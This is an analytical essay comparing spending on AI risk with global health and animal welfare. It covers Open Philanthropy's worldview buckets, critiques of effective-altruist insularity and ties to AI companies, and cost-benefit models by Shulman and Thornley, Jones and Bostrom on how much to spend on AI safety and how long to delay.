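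He illustrated the problem with chickens. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns against cages spared over 200 hens per dollar. If each hen gains two years of a life that is 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life. GiveWell's top charity needed about $100 to save one year of human life. The campaigns therefore do 10,000 times as much good if a year of life has equal value in both species, and none if chickens don't matter. A funder that followed only its best guess about how much chickens matter would give everything to one of the two causes.

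Karnofsky's first answer was that spreading the money across worldviews can do more good in expectation. He guessed that in causes like these, ten times the money achieves only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and $10 million achieves 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. Spending $100 million on the best achieves 10 units, while spreading it evenly achieves 5 + 9 = 14.

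The argument for splitting money among worldviews works only if they are fairly close in value, as Karnofsky acknowledged. On the same assumptions, concentrating the money does more good once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate puts AI work at 4,000 times as good as bednets, so anyone who accepts it can't use this argument to defend malaria prevention. Karnofsky did not take such numbers at face value. After allowing for doubts about expected-value reasoning itself, he considered the plausible worldviews roughly comparable.

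In his other main argument, people with different values make a deal before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever gets the money will support everyone's favourite causes up to the point of diminishing returns. If his guess about returns is right, the rich person's own cause would achieve about half of what it could have, and the other causes would gain enormously.

In January 2018 Open Philanthropy described how it might put this into practice by dividing its money into buckets. A "long-termist" bucket would fund whatever most improved civilisation's long-term prospects. "Near-termist" buckets, one for humans and one that also counted animals, might seek benefits observable in principle within about 50 years. Karnofsky explained that scoring every grant on one scale would probably put all the money behind a single worldview.

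He thought there was easily a 10% chance that he would one day decide that preventing extinction was worth at least a trillion times more than a count of lives saved today would imply. If both views were measured on a single scale, a 10% chance of a trillion-fold multiplier would count as a multiplier of 100 billion, so the long-termist view would outweigh the alternative even though he thought it might well be wrong.

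The answer can also depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose you think it equally likely that a chicken counts for 1% as much as a human and that it counts for nothing. Measured in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.5% on average, and chickens are so cheap to help that helping them looks better than helping humans. If you measure in chicken lives instead, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number, so the average is astronomical and helping humans looks better. Karnofsky knew of no clear principle for choosing between the two units, and thought comparing long-termist and near-termist views raised a similar difficulty.

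Because Open Philanthropy divided its money into separate buckets, it could use longtermist reasoning to rank AI against pandemics or great-power war, but not to redirect the money set aside for malaria. The reasoning did affect the size of the longtermist bucket. Karnofsky expected longtermist work to get at least half of the total, partly because so much value would be at stake if the view was right. He expected about 10% to go to charities like those GiveWell recommends.

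Convinced longtermists can object that, by their figures, every dollar kept for bednets would do thousands of times as much good if spent on the long-term future. The best answer is that some people reject longtermism because they distrust speculative calculations, and another such calculation can't fairly settle whether they are right. The split also had a practical reason, which was that a foundation that funded only long-term work would almost never see results, so it would have trouble learning from its mistakes.

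But these answers don't determine how large each share should be. Karnofsky called an equal split "blunt and unprincipled", and the funders would settle the final shares by judgement. He also did not recommend the approach to individuals who give $100 or even $100,000 a year, so they still have to choose.

### The money and the stated reasons

Open Philanthropy kept its total giving roughly level at first. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky reported well over $100 million of grants in 2018 across six main areas, including AI, and about $70 million more through GiveWell. He was holding money back, partly because fewer long-termist projects were ready to fund. The largest AI grant he reported for 2018 was five years of funding to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

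By 2025 the organisation's total grants were several times larger. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) counts nearly $490 million for "long-term and existential risk", overwhelmingly AI safety, out of roughly $840 million in grants. Long-term work therefore received 58% of the money, close to what Karnofsky had expected in 2018. Global health and development received about $150 million. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* points out that some grants are not public, so the true AI figure may be higher.

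Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and its AI programme is now a fund called Navigating Transformative AI. Coefficient Giving has since sharply increased its global health giving. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) puts the organisation's total commitment to those recommendations at $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028, including $2 billion to expand malaria work. For comparison, Longterm Wiki puts Coefficient Giving's total grants since 2014 at over $4 billion.

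Coefficient Giving no longer presents longtermism as its main reason for funding AI work. Open Philanthropy's 2025 programme page *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which shares its title with Karnofsky's post, says that AI might outperform people in nearly all intellectual domains within a decade or two, with potentially catastrophic effects. Coefficient Giving's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* says that the organisation works where its money will do the most to help others and has no institutional view on AI. In 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start AI safety projects, appealed to urgency and neglect, saying that the world isn't ready and that nobody has taken responsibility for some of the critical problems.

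These reasons are close to those Karnofsky gave in 2016, except that the technology now seems much nearer. Longtermism may still influence the budget. Staff may hold the view but think other reasons persuade more people, and long-term work still received more than half of the money in 2025. But the organisation evidently thinks it can make its case without asking anyone to accept a claim about the far future.

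80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity that Open Philanthropy has long funded, made a similar move in 2025, when it decided to concentrate on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but had continued to promote careers in many other causes. Its stated reasons for the change were that such AI might plausibly arrive by 2030 and that there was limited time to influence it before laws and norms became fixed. 80,000 Hours still described its goal as doing the most good over the long term. Longtermism had been part of its outlook for years, however, while its view of how soon such AI might arrive changed in 2025.

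Another funder, EA Funds, has opened a fund for early-stage AI projects. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says that EA Funds expects most of the grants to achieve little and a few big successes to make up for the rest.

### The charge that the movement funds itself

Jacobin, a socialist magazine, accepts that bednets are a good use of money but objects that effective altruists now spend far more on conferences, think tanks and fellowships for people like themselves. It also argues that AI safety fails two of the funders' own three criteria. In its view, the problem is not tractable because nobody has a robust technical plan for safe AI, and it is hardly neglected when Anthropic is valued at around $1.5 trillion on the stock market.

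At Greaves and MacAskill's figure of $4,000 per life, spending the $490 million from 2025 on bednets would have saved about 120,000 lives, if the charities could have used that much without their costs rising.

The point about neglectedness is the weaker one. Anthropic's valuation reflects the profits that investors expect from its products, and is a poor measure of how much anyone spends on making AI safe. On tractability, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, in *lukeprog's quick takes*, credits dozens of people working mostly behind the scenes with most of the concrete progress on the worst AI risks. His examples include government AI safety institutes, export controls on chips, and companies' own safety policies. These show that the work can change what governments and companies do. How much the changes have lowered the risk, if at all, is as hard to measure as the 1% in Greaves and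 MacAskill's calculation.

Reid announced the new global health money a week after Jacobin's article, though not in reply to it. The announcement weakens the claim that AI spending is crowding out help for the global poor, since the $1 billion committed for 2026 is about twice the long-term total for 2025. Reid reports that only about $373 million of that had gone out in grants by the end of November. Budiman (2026), in *Request for Proposals*, calls the increase in global health and wellbeing "a temporary surge", meant partly to prepare charities for new donors, so the balance of 2026 may not last.

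The complaint about insularity is harder to dismiss. Karnofsky himself worried in 2016 about being in an "echo chamber". In 2018 Open Philanthropy's grants for effective altruism included support for the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, which later published Greaves and MacAskill's working paper. In 2019 Beckstead was leading Open Philanthropy's research into the debatable beliefs behind its own priorities. This doesn't make the argument for longtermism wrong, but a funder that pays for research supporting its priorities should be slow to treat that research as independent confirmation.

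### Ties to AI companies

In the AI Frontiers article *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists are too entangled with the companies that build AI and too willing to let AI systems replace humanity. If the first criticism is right, some of the money meant to reduce AI risk may have increased it.

The clearest test case is the $30 million over three years that Open Philanthropy recommended in March 2017 for OpenAI, then a small non-profit. As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money, because the partnership would give it a say in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Critics within effective altruism objected that it was funding an organisation whose stated goal was to build artificial general intelligence,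 and that the grant would do harm if it made such a system arrive sooner.

The $10 million a year was roughly a third of what OpenAI spent in 2017, but OpenAI had other rich backers and might well have found the money elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's defence depends on how valuable the influence was, and later events count against it. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within days.

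In 2016 Karnofsky warned that it would be easy to do harm in this field through alarmist media coverage, premature regulation, or research that put off leading scientists. He did not list speeding up AI as a danger, and he counted slower development as one of the drawbacks of regulation. He also wanted close links with AI researchers, because he thought they could best judge which technical problems mattered.

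Those links have since also become financial. KQED reports in *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Stan (2026) writes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of AI safety funding depends on AI companies going public. Redwood Research, a non-profit with a $36 million grant that has investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's systems, could receive some of this money. People also move between the two sides. Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was leaving after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude.

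Some of Coefficient Giving's future gains from its AI and biosecurity investments will go to the global poor through the Against Malaria Foundation, according to the charity's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*. The export controls on Muehlhauser's list restrict the AI industry, which suggests that the industry's allies in the movement have not always protected it. Still, an organisation that judges AI companies has a conflict of interest if it relies on donors whose wealth depends on those companies, even when everyone involved is sincere.

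Longtermism makes this objection more serious because it increases the weight of harms as well as benefits. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $30 million of well-chosen spending lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by about 3 in 10 million. If the OpenAI grant raised the risk by that much instead, the expected loss on their restricted estimate would be 30 million lives.

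## Ranking AI risk without counting future generations

If work on AI risk is worth its cost for the people alive today, it can be funded without settling the argument about the far future. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that it meets this standard, as does work on pandemics and nuclear war. Their chapter, in the same volume as Greaves and MacAskill's, applies the cost-benefit test that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution rules.

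### The government's sum

Shulman and Thornley count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates of a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within a century, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. (Ord's figure for nuclear war as an existential catastrophe is far lower, because humanity would probably recover.) Together the three risks come to 17% per century, or about 1.85% per decade. The average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

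Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Instead of deriving the 0.1 figure, they ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them.

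To weigh lives saved against dollars spent, agencies use the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million. Economists estimate it by asking people what they would pay, or by looking at how much more workers earn in dangerous jobs. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million, with a range that started at about $7 million, the figure Shulman and Thornley use.

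| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death (0.1 points × 5/9, since the catastrophe kills 5 billion of at most 9 billion people) | 0.055 points |
| Expected American lives saved, out of 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million each | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Part that goes to Americans already alive (80%) | about $517 billion |

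Even the last figure is well above $400 billion. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that cut, the $11.8 million figure and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

This calculation provides little evidence about AI, though, because AI safety and governance make up at most $10 billion of the cost, and about 94% of the itemised spending goes on pandemics. The cost of Covid-19 also supports the pandemic measures. One estimate puts it at $16 trillion for the United States, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. Shulman and Thornley don't separately estimate what the AI spending would achieve.

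On their cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion passes the test if it cuts the decade's risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. If Ord's 10% estimate is spread evenly over the century, AI work would have to remove only about 0.15% of the decade's AI risk. On Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% estimate, it would have to remove about 15%, which would be hard to achieve with $10 billion.

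### Worthwhile, but compared with what?

A government that funds this package instead of bednets isn't making a mistake by its own standard, but a donor might be. Cutting the chance of losing 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives worldwide in expectation. At $400 billion, that is $80,000 per life, compared with about $4,000 for bednets. A cut of 0.5 points would lower the cost to $16,000 per life. Even if the package removed the whole 1.85% risk, each life would cost about $4,300.

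The two tests come apart because a rich country will pay millions of dollars to save one of its citizens, while a donor can look for the cheapest lives to save anywhere in the world. (Malaria charities couldn't spend $400 billion at $4,000 a life, so the comparison is only fair for smaller sums. It also leaves out the smaller disasters that the package would prevent.)

Because AI is such a small part of the package, it needs a separate calculation. Greaves and MacAskill's method can be applied to the 8 billion people now alive instead of all future generations. If the risk is 0.1% and $1 billion removes 1% of it, the spending saves an expected 80,000 lives, or 0.008 per $100. That is about a third of the bednet benchmark. With Ord's 10% risk estimate, the result is a hundred times higher, far above the benchmark. But if further money does 10 to 100 times less good, AI work's lead shrinks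 or disappears.

| Lives saved per $100, counting only people now alive | First $1 billion | Later money, 10 times less effective | Later money, 100 times less effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk of 0.1% | 0.008 | 0.0008 | 0.00008 |
| AI risk of 10% | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

These figures treat every AI catastrophe as killing everyone, which overstates the benefit of AI work. Ord's 10% also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. The figures also don't account for the many people alive today who will have died of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century. And bednets mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person.

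Gregory Lewis's *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018) counts years of life instead. It assumes a 1% risk of extinction this century and spending of $1 billion every year to remove 1% of that risk, and gets an average of $9,200 per year of life. Lewis thought this was good value compared with extra health care in rich countries, but worse than the best global health charities. A commenter assumed a 10% risk from AI within 50 years and a single extra $1 billion that removes 1% of that risk, and got $125 per life, which matches the 0.8 in the table. Almost all of the difference between the two estimates comes from these assumptions, and neither Lewis nor the commenter had much evidence for how much risk the money would remove.

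### The forum debate

Eli Lifland's *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* examined the popular claim that AI risk is a top priority even for people who don't care about future generations. Lifland roughly estimated that saving a life costs $375 through work on AI risk and $4,500 through GiveWell's charities, and that the equivalent in animal welfare costs $450. By these figures, AI work was 12 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities, but Lifland put little weight on the difference because estimates this rough could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. Lifland also found it suspicious that people would reach the same priority whether or not they valued future lives.

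Dustin Moskovitz, whose money had funded much of the AI work, replied on Twitter that being "merely" 4 to 20 times better was hardly an argument against that work. Luke Muehlhauser agreed, given Lifland's numbers, but thought AI risk was much harder to reduce than Lifland had assumed. He thought donors might have to value future people for AI work to beat bednets, though perhaps not for it to pass a government's test. Another commenter thought the calculation was irrelevant to most people, who wouldn't consult a table of life-years to choose between bigger cages for chickens and saving everyone they love.

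That is a fair point about how to persuade people, but a donor choosing between AI work and bednets still has to compare them. Muehlhauser's position seems the most defensible because it locates the disagreement in the least reliable estimates.

A donor can also value future people without accepting strong longtermism. If the risk is 10% and money is 100 times less effective than the first billion spent, AI work is as cost-effective as bednets when the donor counts 25 billion people, made up of the 8 billion alive now and 17 billion future people. Concern for the next few generations would be enough to reach that total. If the risk is 0.1% and the effectiveness is the same, the donor must count 2.5 trillion people, and the case does depend on the far future.

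### Does longtermism ask too much?

Shulman and Thornley also have a political reason for leaving longtermism out. They say the argument from the size of the future "overshoots", because if it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, a tiny cut in existential risk can justify almost any sacrifice now. Voters would throw out a government that made such sacrifices, for example by cutting Social Security and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, or to pay scientists to give up slightly risky research.

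Ord disagreed in an online discussion of the chapter. He argued that longtermists can accept limits on the sacrifices a government may impose. People who think that everyone matters equally wherever they were born don't usually conclude that a government may impose unlimited sacrifices on its citizens to help foreigners. He added that his proposal in *The Precipice* was modest, with 1% of the world's output as a possible long-term target. One of the pair replied that they were objecting only to the argument from vast numbers. Other longtermist arguments may not imply excessive sacrifices, but they don't establish how much risk $1 billion has to remove before a government should spend it.

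Ord is right that longtermists needn't be fanatics about policy. Greaves and MacAskill's main claim is only about which options are best, so it leaves room for limits on what governments may demand. But those limits come from other parts of ethics, because the longtermist calculation, unlike Shulman and Thornley's test, sets no limit itself.

They also think longtermists would lose little by adopting it, because the best ways to cut existential risk already pass the test and each measure reduces the benefit of the next. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving the first chance cuts the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. Halving the second as well cuts it by only another 0.25 points.

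The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how steeply returns fall in practice. Refuges are the clearest exception, because they would save few people alive today but might allow humanity to recover. Shulman and Thornley propose that governments fund them only as much as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the future. At $5 a year per American, that would be $1.65 billion a year.

### How much to spend on AI

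The economist Charles Jones reaches much larger sums for AI alone. During Covid-19, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts put the risk from AI higher than that. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a typical American who divides their income between consumption and safety for ten years. The danger then strikes once, and if the person survives, they enjoy the rest of their life. The best share of income to spend on safety, *s*, satisfies:

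*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones starts with cautious values: 0.01 for effectiveness, a 1% risk, and a life worth $10 million, or 180 years of consumption. Multiplying 0.01, 1% and 180 gives 1.8%, so it would be worth spending nearly 2% of GDP to reduce the risk.

In the full model, Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, the optimum averages 8.1%, although it is zero in a third of them. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the optimum rises from 15.8% to 29.5%.

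These shares look too high by Jones's own valuation of life. At about $85,000 of GDP per person, spending 15.8% for ten years costs each American about $134,000 and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones says avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000, so this reduction is worth only about $33,000. The March 2025 version of the paper seems to count ten years of safety spending as a benefit but only one year of it as a cost. Counting all ten years of cost in the same equations lowers the best share to zero for someone who cares only about people now alive, and to about 5% for someone who also cares about that one future generation.

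A budget of zero isn't sensible either, since it follows from Jones's pessimism about how much spending reduces the risk. In Jones's model, the first $1 billion removes only about 0.001% of the risk, compared with 1% in Greaves and MacAskill's calculation. If the true figure is anywhere near 1%, the first billions are well worth spending for the sake of living Americans alone. A commenter in the forum discussion *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* also asked how much risk reduction a dollar buys, and feared that $100 billion a year might even do net harm, because many people in the field already accuse one another of making the danger worse.

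### How long to wait

The two outlooks differ more sharply on delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when superintelligence should arrive if only people now alive count. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and give them about 1,400. Launching it at once then raises their life expectancy if the risk that everyone dies is below 97%, since (1 − risk) × 1,400 is then more than 40. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

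This compares launching now with never launching. Waiting for safety research may be better than both, but people die in the meantime, about 1 in 40 each year in Bostrom's model. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year. One year's wait raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%, and the year's deaths roughly cancel it. So the best delay is short:

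| Risk if launched now | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no delay | no delay | 7 months |
| 20% | no delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | no delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to test. So for many inputs, the best course in his model is to build that system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full release. He also warns that a badly run pause could push development into secret or military programmes.

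For someone who counts future generations, ordinary deaths while superintelligence is delayed matter very little by comparison. If humanity has 10,000 centuries ahead of it, as in Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, a century's delay loses 0.01% of the total, and cutting AI risk by more than 0.01 percentage points would outweigh that loss. Other dangers during the delay matter more. If superintelligence would end the risk of engineered pandemics, which Ord puts at 1 in 30 per century, a century's delay has to cut AI risk by more than 3 percentage points to make up for that risk. That is a large cut, but if AI risk is 10%, the delay could still be worthwhile.

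Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. Other critics objected online that living people care about more than their own remaining years, including their children's lives and the survival of humanity. Bostrom agreed, and said he endorses the person-affecting view only as one part of a fuller view. Adding those concerns would presumably lengthen the delays in his table.

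The prospect of 1,400-year lives raises AI's place in the ranking less than one might expect, because a child saved from malaria could live that long too. It matters more for the choice between kinds of AI work. Research that makes an early launch safer is valuable whether or not one counts future generations, but a campaign for a long moratorium, such as the one Ord now favours, is much easier to justify to people who do count them.
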